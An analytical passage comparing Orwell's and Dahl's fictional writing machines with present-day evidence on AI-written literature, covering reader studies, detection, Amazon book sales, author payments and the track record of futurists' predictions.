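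Readers' preference for the AI poems is harder to dismiss than their guesses about authorship. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. The versificator's poems also have regular rhymes and an obvious feeling. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, so the result is mainly useful as evidence about readers.

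Literary prose is a more demanding test. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs. Both had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, using the same instructions and twenty samples of the author's work. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage that the writers had to imitate. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them.

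| Readers | Question | Chose AI with instructions and samples | Chose AI trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The study gives the first column of results only as odds ratios, which are the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, the square root of this ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The experts' ratio for quality was 0.13, so their odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 0.36 to 1, a probability of about 27 percent.

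Extra training therefore changed the experts' minds and also made the AI prose much harder to detect. Pangram, one of the programs Graphite later used, caught 97 percent of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3 percent of those from the specially trained models. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts voted against ordinary AI prose partly because it was full of clichés, which the extra training largely removed.

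The contest wasn't entirely equal, because the trained models had learned from everything an author had published, while the human writers received twenty excerpts. The writers also had to imitate someone else, which few novelists do professionally. A 450-word passage doesn't test whether a model can keep a plot and its characters consistent for 300 pages. But Orwell expected anything written by machine to be rubbish, and the expert readers chose the machine's passage more than half the time.

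The largest test is a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", which *The New York Times* published on March 9, 2026 (John Tures, *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). It had five pairs of short passages, with human authors including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54 percent preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*.

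The quiz had many more readers than the other tests but a weaker design. An AI model picked the human passages and then wrote its own version of each. A blogger who took the quiz complained in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human samples weren't especially good and that many readers would recognise one of them. Anyone could take part, and five passages are too few to represent all of literature. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general public can't stand machine prose.

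None of these readers had to finish a book, pay for it or recommend it to a friend. The tests show that people often don't object to the words, though the disclosure effect suggests many object to the source. Orwell doesn't say whether the woman at the washing line knows who or what composed her song.

### The Rewrite Squad

Orwell's third prediction was that people would stay on to correct the machines' work, and that job now exists. In 2024 the BBC reported on a man it called Benjamin Miller, who had led a team of more than sixty writers and editors producing marketing articles. His company first had ChatGPT write drafts for the team to edit, then dismissed everyone but Miller, who was left to make the articles sound more human. Illustrators who now redraw pictures their clients made with image generators do similar work.

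Publishers might want such an arrangement because it could save them money. The expert writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study would charge $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Training a model on one author and generating the same number of words typically cost $81. The raw text wouldn't be a publishable novel, but a publisher could pay an editor $5,000 to turn it into one and still spend about a fifth of the writer's fee.

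Readers in Oceania can't tell which parts of a novel the machine wrote and which the Rewrite Squad changed, and today's readers have the same difficulty. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, a study from November 2025, asked people to judge texts that ranged from purely human to purely AI, with lightly and heavily edited AI text in between. They were right 19 percent of the time overall. Of 30 texts written by people, they judged 13 to be AI and 12 to be a mixture. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the participants clearly suspected human writers too.

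Orwell once made a mistake of this kind himself. In "Boys' Weeklies" (1940), he assumed that the school stories in two magazines, the *Gem* and the *Magnet*, must have been the work of many writers using a style designed to be easy to copy. The stories had appeared every week for thirty years under the names Martin Clifford and Frank Richards. Charles Hamilton, who had written most of them under both names, corrected Orwell in the magazine *Horizon*.

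Orwell's prediction about repairers was less accurate. Every novel-writing machine in Oceania seems to need a mechanic like Julia nearby. Today's models also need engineers and technicians, but a publisher that uses a chatbot doesn't have to employ them, because they work for AI companies and data centres, where one group can serve millions of writers.

### Who gives the directives

Orwell's machines belong to a government with no competitors, whereas private companies own most of today's leading models and people use them for their own purposes. In Oceania, the proles can buy a machine-made song but can't request one, and a Party member who starts a private diary risks death or a labour camp. A chatbot user gives the instructions, reads the draft and revises it, work that the novel divides between a Planning Committee and a Rewrite Squad.

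Orwell knew that private firms could also turn out formula fiction. Two companies owned all ten of the boys' papers he discussed in his 1940 essay. He gave the machines to the state in *1984* because the novel is about tyranny, not because he had worked out who was likely to build them.

Some central control does exist. Since August 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Elsewhere, a few companies decide what their models will refuse to write and which kinds of answer to reward in training. Their decisions affect a vast amount of text, though users can switch to a competitor or run an open model on their own computer. The experiments with story ideas showed that different models tend to give many people similar suggestions, though no committee ordered this. That similarity is closer to Oceania's six plots than the ownership of the models is.

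Orwell's kaleidoscopes can rearrange the same pieces forever because the Ministry of Truth has no use for new knowledge, but developers of language models want new human writing. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and the technology chief of an AI company, asks what will fuel the models if people stop creating knowledge independently of them.

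On the four questions, Orwell foresaw the capability of generative AI, although he underestimated how well it could write. His machines write popular lyrics unaided and longer fiction that people then repair. He partly foresaw the form, with the right division of work but the wrong mechanism and owner. He also partly foresaw the social reaction, because readers often accept machine writing until somebody labels it. He was partly right about labor too, since he predicted the editing jobs but didn't mention what happened to the novelists. He also gave the Fiction Department a large staff, whereas a modern publisher would try to save on wages.

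### Whether slop is Orwell's prediction

*Slop* is the common name for low-quality AI output that people publish in bulk, and Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. It includes articles that exist only to carry advertisements, fake pictures that attract clicks, and some of the AI-written books sold online. According to an essay in Quillette (2026), Orwell predicted that synthetic text could replace human writing, though he couldn't have foreseen the AI revolution.

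There is a good case for this reading. Orwell described writing as a bulk commodity, made cheaply from a few formulas for readers its makers don't respect, then lightly edited by people. Someone who uses a chatbot to publish two hundred articles a day about mattresses regards them much as Julia regards novels. Orwell also saw that the machine wouldn't need to be brilliant, because publishers had already lowered their standards to what a formula could supply.

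But Orwell's Ministry makes its rubbish for a political purpose, to keep the proles occupied, and forbids anything better. Most slop exists because one more article costs almost nothing to produce and might earn a few cents, and nobody has to plan it or even read it before publication. Oceania could end its rubbish by changing a policy, while ending slop on the open web would require thousands of unconnected people to stop producing it.

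The audiences also differ. The versificator's song is a hit, whereas most AI articles and songs find hardly any audience. People also use *slop* as an insult because they object to machine writing. They can still compare it with a great deal of human writing, old and new, while Orwell's Ministry suppresses or rewrites whatever might show the proles what they are missing.

Orwell therefore described slop's methods and quality well, but was wrong about why people would make it and how the public would receive it. Calling slop Orwellian may mislead people about the remedy. A law against government propaganda would do nothing about the mattress articles, but search engines can reduce the reward for publishing them by ranking them lower.

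The word also doesn't fit everything people do with machine-made material. Near the end of the novel, Winston hears the woman singing the same song. He now finds her beautiful, and thinks that if there is hope, it lies with people like her. She sings a versificator's words with her own voice and feeling. Songwriters who finish a Suno demo with their producers do something similar.

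## Dahl's story of an automated fiction business, 1953

In "The Great Automatic Grammatizator", Roald Dahl imagined a private company with a writing machine and worked out what would happen to everyone else who sold stories. Orwell's novel-writing machines, by contrast, belonged to a government that didn't need to make money from them. Dahl was then writing stories for adults and was not yet famous for children's books. He had sold some of his stories to the *Saturday Evening Post*, *Collier's* and the *Ladies' Home Journal*, the same magazines that the inventor in his story plans to supply by machine.

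Open Culture's *When Roald Dahl Wrote a Story Predicting the Rise of ChatGPT* (2026) dates the story to 1954, while Author Wars' *The Great Automatic Grammatisator* dates it to 1953. The earlier year is right, because the story appeared in Dahl's collection *Someone Like You*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dahl, Roald* lists a New York edition of that book in 1953 and a shorter London edition in 1954. No magazine seems to have printed the story first.

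### An engineer undercuts the writers

Adolph Knipe, an engineer, has just finished an electric calculator that delights his boss, Mr. Bohlen. Knipe would rather be an author, but magazines have rejected hundreds of his stories. He realizes that the rules of English grammar are almost mathematical, so a machine built like the calculator could arrange words instead of numbers. It would need a vocabulary in its memory and a supply of plots, and Knipe already has a folder full of plots.

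Bohlen believes the machine would work but can't see how it would make money, until Knipe tells him that a magazine will pay up to $2,500 for one story. Consumer prices have risen about twelvefold since 1953, so that is closer to $30,000 in today's money than to the nearly $40,000 that Open Culture gives. Knipe then compares stories to carpets and chairs, saying that factories beat the people who made those by hand and customers didn't mind. He admits that the machine's stories may be worse, but says, "It's the cost of production that counts."

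The two men sell the stories through a front company and later adapt the machine to write novels. The operator presses buttons to choose the kind of book, the theme and a style, such as Hemingway's, Faulkner's or Joyce's. The machine then takes about fifteen minutes to write the novel, while the operator uses pedals and stops to control qualities such as tension, humour and passion.

Knipe's last step is to remove the competition by offering established writers a lifetime income if they never write again and let him put their names on the machine's books. LitCharts' *The Great Automatic Grammatizator* notes that some refuse, but most sign. Within a year the machine is producing at least half of all novels and stories published in English. In the final lines the narrator turns out to be a writer with nine hungry children and Knipe's contract on his desk. The website Roald Dahl Fans quotes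 his prayer for the strength "to let our children starve".

Adolph Knipe's name also sounds like that of Alfred Knopf, Dahl's publisher, according to the website. Like many writers of such stories, Dahl was insulting the literary market, where the magazines can't tell a machine's work from a person's. His account of the business is coherent even as satire, because each of Knipe's steps follows from low cost.

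### Grammar, plots and the passion pedal

The weakest part of Knipe's plan is its reliance on grammar. Grammatical rules exclude most ways of ordering a set of words, but they don't supply anything to say. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky illustrated this with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that means nothing. Knipe gets around the problem by feeding in plots, so his invention is a 1920s plot machine that also writes the sentences.

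Dahl doesn't explain how the machine can imitate Hemingway. Knipe gives it verbs, nouns and plots, but no novels. The developers of a language model, by contrast, need the books of the writers it will compete with. Writers in Dahl's story lose their market to the machine but contribute nothing to it until Knipe wants to use their names.

Dahl predicted the controls better. A user today types a request for a tense, funny wartime romance of 80,000 words instead of pressing buttons and pedals, but the choices are much the same. Knipe also tries to make the prose pass as human. He says nearly every writer puts one long, obscure word into each story to seem clever, so he has stocked the machine with such words. Language models' vocabulary has had the opposite effect, because readers came to treat words the models used often, such as "delve", as signs that a machine had written the text.

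Dahl foresaw a machine that turns a few choices into a saleable novel in minutes. He was nearly right about what the user would do but wrong about how the machine would work, and he imagined a single company keeping it to itself.

### How few copies a machine-made novel has to sell

Knipe's argument about cost can be tested with real prices. Expert writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript, while a specially trained model's version costs $81. Amazon pays self-publishers 70 percent of the price of most e-books, or about $3.49 on a $4.99 book before a small delivery fee. At that rate, the human manuscript would have to sell around 7,200 copies to cover its cost, and the model's would have to sell 24. Spending another $500 on a cover and a proofreader for the model's version would raise its total to 167 copies.

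Somebody who needs to sell only 167 copies of a book can afford to publish ones that hardly anyone wants and try again next week, unlike a person who spends six months on each novel. So the machine could hurt human writers even if readers nearly always preferred the human books.

### Fourteen thousand novels on Amazon

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues tested this on actual sales. They randomly sampled self-published genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They obtained the full text of 14,419 e-books and ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that the detector doesn't label as human. Readers were not told whether any of the books contained AI text.

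The table gives each group's share of the sample, and of the sales up to 90 days after release.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Based on the shares in the table, a book in the bottom row sold, on average, about half as many copies as a book with no AI text. Readers also paid about 8 percent less per copy. Knipe planned to undercut human writers, but this discount is small given how much further costs have fallen for the people publishing these books. They seem to have used the saving mainly to publish more books. Some successful ones weren't cheap. The top earner among the books with more than a quarter AI text took $643,000 on 80,431 copies, or about $8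 each.

Sales rose steeply over the period these averages cover. Books with more than a quarter AI text had almost no sales in early 2023, but made up about 20 percent of the sample's sales by the spring of 2026. Including books with a little AI text brings the share to nearly 40 percent. Dahl's machine accounts for half of all fiction in its first full year, which is a faster rise and a higher share than in this sample, though this part of the book trade is moving toward his figure.

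Whether human writers earn less as a result is harder to establish. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of released books grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. The book count is a running total that starts from zero in January 2023, which makes the comparison look worse than it is. If writers had released the same number every quarter, the total after 13 quarters would still have been 13 times the first quarter's, so 38-fold growth means that an average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first.

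A fairer measure is what a book earns in its first three months. These earnings were lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, they fell in seven of the eight, so weak AI books pulling down the average are not the only cause. The exception was fantasy and horror, the genre with the least AI text, where human-written books earned 35 percent more. AI books taking sales from human ones would produce this pattern, but so would a fashion for fantasy, and the study can't separate the two.

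Several other details affect how much to trust these numbers. One of the five largest American publishers supplied the sales data, and large publishers stand to gain if courts accept that AI books damage the market. The detector can also flag a chapter that a person wrote and then had a chatbot polish. But the researchers left out books that sold almost nothing, so AI text probably makes up more than 20 percent of everything people upload. FlowingData (2026) describes another project, in which two business professors gathered data on ten million Amazon books. New e-books rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon said its own figures showed less growth but wouldn't share them.

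### Coral Hart's 370 novels

A South African romance writer in her forties who calls herself Coral Hart comes closest to running Knipe's business. She says she has published more than 370 books since February 2025, about four a week, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She has 21 pen names, according to Life.ru's *370 романов и шестизначный доход* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. Hart makes up her pen names instead of buying the names of well-known authors as Knipe does.

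She writes the concept, characters and outline. Language models then draft and edit the book, and a human proofreader checks for mistakes and phrases that would reveal the use of AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, reports that she uses several models because each has a weakness. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue and terrible at prose. Grok writes the sex scenes but is "completely unhinged" at other moments. Knipe's operators have a similar problem with the passion pedal. The Decoder reports that one of her programs wrote a whole novel during an interview with The New York Times. It took about 45 minutes, three times as long as Dahl's machine needs.

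Hart published more than 200 novels in 2025, none of them a big hit, and sold about 50,000 copies in all, according to Futurism. That is around 250 copies per book. At $3.49 a copy, each book would have brought in about $870, far too little for someone who spends months on a novel. All of them together would have brought in about $175,000, in line with the six-figure income she reported.

Her more recent claims need more caution. Whitehead (2026), in *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels*, reports her claims that she has earned $1 million this year and that one book reached Amazon's top 100. The Straits Times also reports more than a million books sold. Going from 50,000 copies to a million in a year would be extraordinary, so the total may include free copies or the novels she wrote before she used AI. Nobody seems to have checked her accounts. She also has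 a reason to advertise her success, because she sells software for writing novels with AI and runs a coaching business that has taught more than 1,600 people to do it.

Knipe would never have sold that software, because his profits depend on nobody else having the machine. Hart makes some of her money by selling it to her competitors, as the sellers of plot wheels did. Like her customers, about half of the more than 1,200 authors in a BookBub survey said they used generative AI, often for marketing and administration. Dahl imagined writers fighting the machine or surrendering to it, but didn't consider that they might use it themselves.

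### Hidden machines and accused authors

Dahl's readers don't know that a machine wrote their novels, because the covers carry the names of real authors. Real sellers of AI-written fiction often hide its origin too. Hart doesn't tell readers that AI wrote the books under her current pen names. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a company that publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them, told The New York Times, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." Since 2023 Amazon has required self-publishers to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell shoppers.

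The story ends before the public finds out, so Dahl never had to imagine readers who suspect any book of being written by a machine. Hart, who says openly that she uses AI, told AFP that she had received "tens of thousands" of hate messages and several death threats, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *370 Books in 20 Months* (2026) reports. Other authors have lost contracts or prizes while denying that they used AI.

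The best-known case is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Pangram scored the book as 78 percent AI, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Ballard denied using AI and said that someone she had hired to edit the book might have introduced it. Hachette cancelled the American edition anyway and pulped the British copies.

In tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, Pangram wrongly flagged only about 4 human texts in 10,000. At that rate, testing one text from each of the 3.5 million titles that American self-publishers registered in 2025 would wrongly flag about 1,400. But a chance error in one passage couldn't produce a score of 78 percent for a whole novel, so much of *Shy Girl* probably did pass through an AI model at some stage. The score doesn't identify who used the model, so Ballard's explanation is compatible with the evidence against her. A publisher that wants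 to be fair would also have to look at drafts and emails.

Authors can also suffer for other people's decisions. The organisers of New Zealand's main book awards disqualified two works of fiction by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither from the 2026 prize because their covers contained AI-generated images. Neither author had designed her cover, and the organisers had introduced the rule after the covers were finished. Johnson said she had thought the picture on hers, a cat with human teeth, was a photograph. The writer in Fortune complains that publishers get gentler treatment. When an AI-generated stock image appeared on the cover of a novel by the best-selling fantasy author Sarah J. Maas, Bloomsbury said it hadn't known, and the matter largely ended there.

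Not all prize committees have reacted this way. The Japanese novelist Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize in 2024 and kept it after saying that about 5 percent of her winning novel came word for word from ChatGPT. She had used that text for the replies of an AI chatbot in the novel, so readers could see a reason for it.

Dahl correctly foresaw that people would buy machine-made fiction published under a human name, but he did not foresee that human writers would come under suspicion once everyone knew such fiction existed.

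### What authors earn and expect

The magazines in Dahl's story paid very well. One story at Knipe's top price was worth about $30,000 in today's money. The Authors Guild found that full-time American authors earned a median of $10,000 from their books in all of 2022. In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found that people who spent most of their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 that year, down from £12,330 in 2006.

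Language models did not cause that decline, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Television destroyed the market that Knipe wanted to corner by drawing away its readers and advertisers. *Collier's* closed in January 1957, a little over three years after the story came out, and the *Saturday Evening Post* ceased publication in 1969, before a revival in 1971. Dahl had imagined the threat to short stories as a cheaper way of writing them, rather than a competing form of entertainment.

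Novelists now expect the threat Dahl described. In 2025 Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge University, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Thirty-nine percent said it had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to do so in future. Worried novelists were probably more willing to answer, and few can know why a particular book sold badly. The romance novelist Jess Michaels told The New York Times that her sales had dropped steeply as ChatGPT improved, though the cause is uncertain in her case too. Her account does fit what Chakrabarty and colleagues found in romance, where human-written books were earning less.

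### Payment for books already written

AI companies have started paying some authors, though on terms very unlike Knipe's. The largest payment came from a lawsuit against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a library from pirate websites was not. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. Authors often have to share the money with their publishers, so a novelist with five books on the list might receive a single payment of about $7,500. An author whose publisher had never registered the copyright in the United States gets nothing.

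| | Knipe's contract | Anthropic's settlement | A licence for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | Future silence and the use of a name | Copies the company made in the past | Use of an existing book for a fixed time |
| May the author keep writing? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long payment lasts | For life | One payment | One payment per term |
| Can the author refuse? | Yes, but then has to compete | Yes, and may sue separately | Yes |

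The last column describes deals like the one HarperCollins offered some of its authors in November 2024. An AI company would pay $5,000 to use a nonfiction book for three years, and the author would get half. One recipient, the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith, posted the offer online and called it abominable. The deal he said he would accept was like Knipe's contract. It would pay him enough that he never had to work again, which he said was what the technology was for.

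In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that companies supplying data to AI developers were recruiting poets and novelists for paid work writing training examples. Unlike Knipe, who has no use for new writing, a developer would lose a source of material by persuading the best authors to stop.

None of these payments compensates authors for competition from the finished model, and American courts haven't settled whether the law should require that. One question in a fair use case is whether the copying harms the market for the original work. Alsup thought competition from a model's output was no more a copyright problem than competition from schoolchildren who had learned to write well. Two days later another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, disagreed in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by thirteen authors. He wrote that a flood of machine-made books could dilute the market for human ones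 and might defeat a fair use defence. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered no evidence of such harm.

Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote their Amazon study partly to fill that gap. They also looked for traces of existing books in the bestsellers by counting expressions of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a vast sample of the internet. One example is "cross my eyes and puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk". Such expressions covered 41.6 percent of the text in 200 bestsellers with substantial AI content, 37.2 percent in 200 self-published bestsellers with none, and 19.1 percent in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary awards. The difference between AI and human bestsellers is real but small, and much smaller than the difference between popular and prize-winning fiction. The result shows that the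 AI books reuse unusual phrases, but it doesn't show that a model copied any particular author.

Writers also have less formal reasons to resent the training. Entangled Text's *Novelist traces AI-written fake fan mail to a scam compound* (2026) describes a novelist who gets AI-written fan emails almost every day from senders who want a few hundred dollars to promote his books. He pointed out that the AI writing these emails had learned from authors' work, and cited the Anthropic settlement.

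### Why nobody offers Knipe's contract

Paying a writer to stop makes sense only for a company that collects the sales she gives up. Suppose a novelist's books bring in $50,000 a year, and her readers would spend all of that on machine-made novels if she retired. Ignoring the small cost of production, a company that made all the machine-made novels could pay her almost $50,000 a year and still profit. A company with 1 percent of that market would gain only about $500 a year from her retirement, and its competitors would gain the rest without paying her.

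Dahl's plot depends on a monopoly, which was a reasonable guess in 1953. His machine is enormous, and only Bohlen's firm knows how to build it. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading language model, too, but they compete to sell subscriptions to anyone. Authors therefore face thousands of small rivals who use these models, none of whom can afford to buy them out. This may be worse for the individual author than Dahl's version, in which those who accept the buyout at least get an income for life.

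Dahl was also partly right about labor. The Amazon figures seem to support his description of the pressure on writers who hold out, but the compensation he invented hasn't appeared. His claim that one firm would produce half of English-language fiction hasn't come true yet either.

The nearest thing to a dominant firm in this trade is a retailer, Amazon, through which most self-published e-books in the United States go on sale. Amazon can change the order of its search results, limit how many titles an account may upload (three a day since 2023) or label AI text. It doesn't need to own a novel-writing machine, because it keeps at least 30 percent of a book's price whether a person or a machine wrote it.

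## The track record of serious forecasts

People still quote Zamyatin, Orwell and Dahl because the machines they imagined resemble real ones. A fairer test of foresight is to take a set of forecasts collected for another reason and count the failures as well as the successes.

### A hundred and ten books about the future

The London publisher Kegan Paul issued a series called To-Day and To-Morrow between 1923 and 1931. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* describes 110 short books by more than a hundred writers. Each book set out the present state of a subject and then projected its future, usually about a lifetime ahead. The editor, C. K. Ogden, chose the writers before anyone could know who would be right. Max Saunders, a professor of English, wrote the first full-length study of the series.

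Some of the predictions were very good. In the first volume, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane expected wind power, genetic modification and babies grown outside the womb, and researchers have since tested an artificial womb on lambs. In 1924 the physicist Archibald Low wrote that people would soon chat to friends in the street "with the help of a pocket wireless set". Saunders also lists some bad predictions in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. Haldane doubted that nuclear power would work, and Oliver Stewart expected long-distance passengers to travel by flying boat. In 1928, just after the first talking picture came out, the critic Ernest Betts declared that films would still be silent in a hundred years.

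In Ego Media's *To-Day and To-Morrow Online*, Saunders writes that predictions of this kind turn out wrong more often than right, though he doesn't calculate a success rate.

Nobody in the series predicted the electronic computer, although the first programmable one, Colossus, was running by the end of 1943. Saunders, in *imagined futures*, says some of the writers "nearly got computers". H. Stafford Hatfield argued in 1928 that machines already had stronger limbs and sharper senses than people, and lacked only a "mechanical brain" to connect the two. But he was thinking mostly of automatic controls, and assumed navigating an aircraft was too complicated for a machine. A year later the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined human brains living on inside machines and sharing thoughts by radio. Saunders sees the wireless internet in this, but every thought on Bernal's network still comes from a human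 brain.

These writers could have used clues such as the Vickers Predictor, a mechanical calculator that from 1928 worked out where an anti-aircraft gun should aim, but none of them mentions it. Ego Media attributes the gap partly to their habit of seeing machines as mechanical extensions of the body. That habit also leaves little room for a machine artist, because a tool that extends the hand still needs someone to decide what to draw.

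The series covered the arts thoroughly. Routledge, which reissued the books, lists volumes on the future of art, the theatre and the English novel. Among the volumes Saunders discusses, Bonamy Dobrée's *Timotheus* (1925) comes closest to machine-made art. Its narrator visits a theatre of the future where plays have almost no words, and changing light and rhythm work directly on the audience's emotions. The book predicts special effects well, but its machinery only stages the plays. *We* had already been published in English, so readers of new fiction could have come across the idea of a machine that composes.

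### Nineteen predictions for 2023

Newspapers in 1923 also printed predictions for a hundred years ahead. *Blast From The Past* (2023) collects some of them, and 19 are specific enough to check.

| Result by 2023 | Number | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | Watch-size radio telephones; a US population of 300 million (it was about 335 million) |
| Doubtful | 3 | A "wireless war"; flights from Chicago to Hamburg in 18 hours (they take less); no mail between New York and San Francisco |
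| Wrong | 14 | A four-hour working day; spotless cities; radio in place of petrol; the end of disease and most doctors; the end of cancer; an average life of 100 years; universal beauty; women with shaved heads and blackened teeth; men in curlers; electrified water jets that make armies obsolete; everyday telepathy; freighters at 1,000 miles an hour; no private kitchens; no newspapers since the 1970s |

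Without the three doubtful predictions, 2 of 16 came true, or 12.5 percent. Counting all three as successes raises this to 5 of 19, or 26 percent. Both figures are probably too low for the newspapers of 1923 as a whole, because the collection is meant to be funny and so favors absurd predictions over sensible ones. None of the 19 is about machine-made art, although several share the faith in electricity that Webster mocked that year.

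Archibald Low predicted the water jets and the telepathy, and published his prediction of the pocket wireless a year later. Quoting only the wireless prediction makes him seem more accurate than he was.

### How luck produces prophets

To see how easily this happens, suppose 200 writers each publish 20 predictions, each with a 5 percent chance of coming true by luck. The probability that a writer gets exactly *k* right is the number of ways to choose *k* predictions from 20, times 0.05 to the power *k*, times 0.95 to the power 20 − *k*.

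| Correct predictions | Probability for one writer | Expected number of writers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 72 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 75 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 38 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 12 |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 3 |

A century later, a journalist finds the three writers at the bottom of the table and prints the four best predictions from each. Readers see a dozen striking hits, but not the other 48 predictions by the same writers or the 3,940 by everybody else. If the three published another 20 predictions each, each could expect to get one right, like everyone else in the example.

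Forecasters differ in knowledge and judgment, so a good record isn't always luck. But a reader who sees only the correct forecasts can't tell skill from luck.

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a test designed to avoid this error. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a common objection to such claims when he asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, including those who did not become famous for being right.

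In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for entertaining stories, so he asked for a score of their nonfiction, which few people had read for its accuracy. Arb Research, a consultancy, gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Its researchers used software and manual searches to find predictions in the files, and contractors helped grade them.

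The graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also recorded whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The figures below cover predictions for at least thirty years ahead.

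| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Success rate without the ambiguous and near misses | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Success rate if they count as failures | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Difficult predictions: right / wrong | 10 / 11 | 14 / 10 | 1 / 16 |

Asimov's best predictions were specific. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would study documents and photographs on telephone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars within about 35 years, but in 1964 he foresaw that somebody could run a business from Bali as easily as from London. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would probably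 still be looking for a cure, so he could claim to be right either way.

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report*, sums up the three writers' predictions as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky reads the results more favorably. He is impressed that Asimov got nearly half of such unobvious predictions right, calls Clarke solid and dismisses Heinlein as unserious. He argues that novelists' casual guesses did well enough that people should take today's much more careful forecasts about AI seriously.

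In one of his failed forecasts from 1964, Asimov shared the belief that machines would leave creative work to people, although Strachey's program had composed its love letters more than a decade earlier. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) quotes his expectation that automation would leave most people bored, and that the few with creative work would be "the true elite of mankind".

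### Why graders disagree

The difference between 44 and 35 percent for Asimov comes entirely from how near misses are counted. A strict critic of Karnofsky's argument counts them as failures and also objects to many of the predictions that Arb graded as right. One was that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster human creativity, a prediction that no outcome could have proved wrong. Others only required an existing trend to continue.

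Individual grades can also be disputed, some as too generous and others as too harsh. The graders accepted Heinlein's prediction that one electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent by radar, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. But they rejected his 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years because they took it to mean travel for the masses, even though Yuri Gagarin went into space twelve years later.

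Another weakness of the difficulty scores is that graders knew how each prediction had turned out when they judged how hard it had been. Precise detail looks like insight in a prediction that came true, but may look merely eccentric in one that failed. This could help explain why Clarke seems to have done better on difficult predictions than on his predictions overall.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's score depends even more on the grading rules. Admirers have credited him with an 86 percent success rate. Karnofsky's critic graded the list of predictions one admirer cited and counted 4 of the 59 as correct, or 7 percent. In a volunteer project that Karnofsky describes, 52 percent of the ratings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 were flatly "false". Karnofsky still rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine, because the predictions were bold and some came true.

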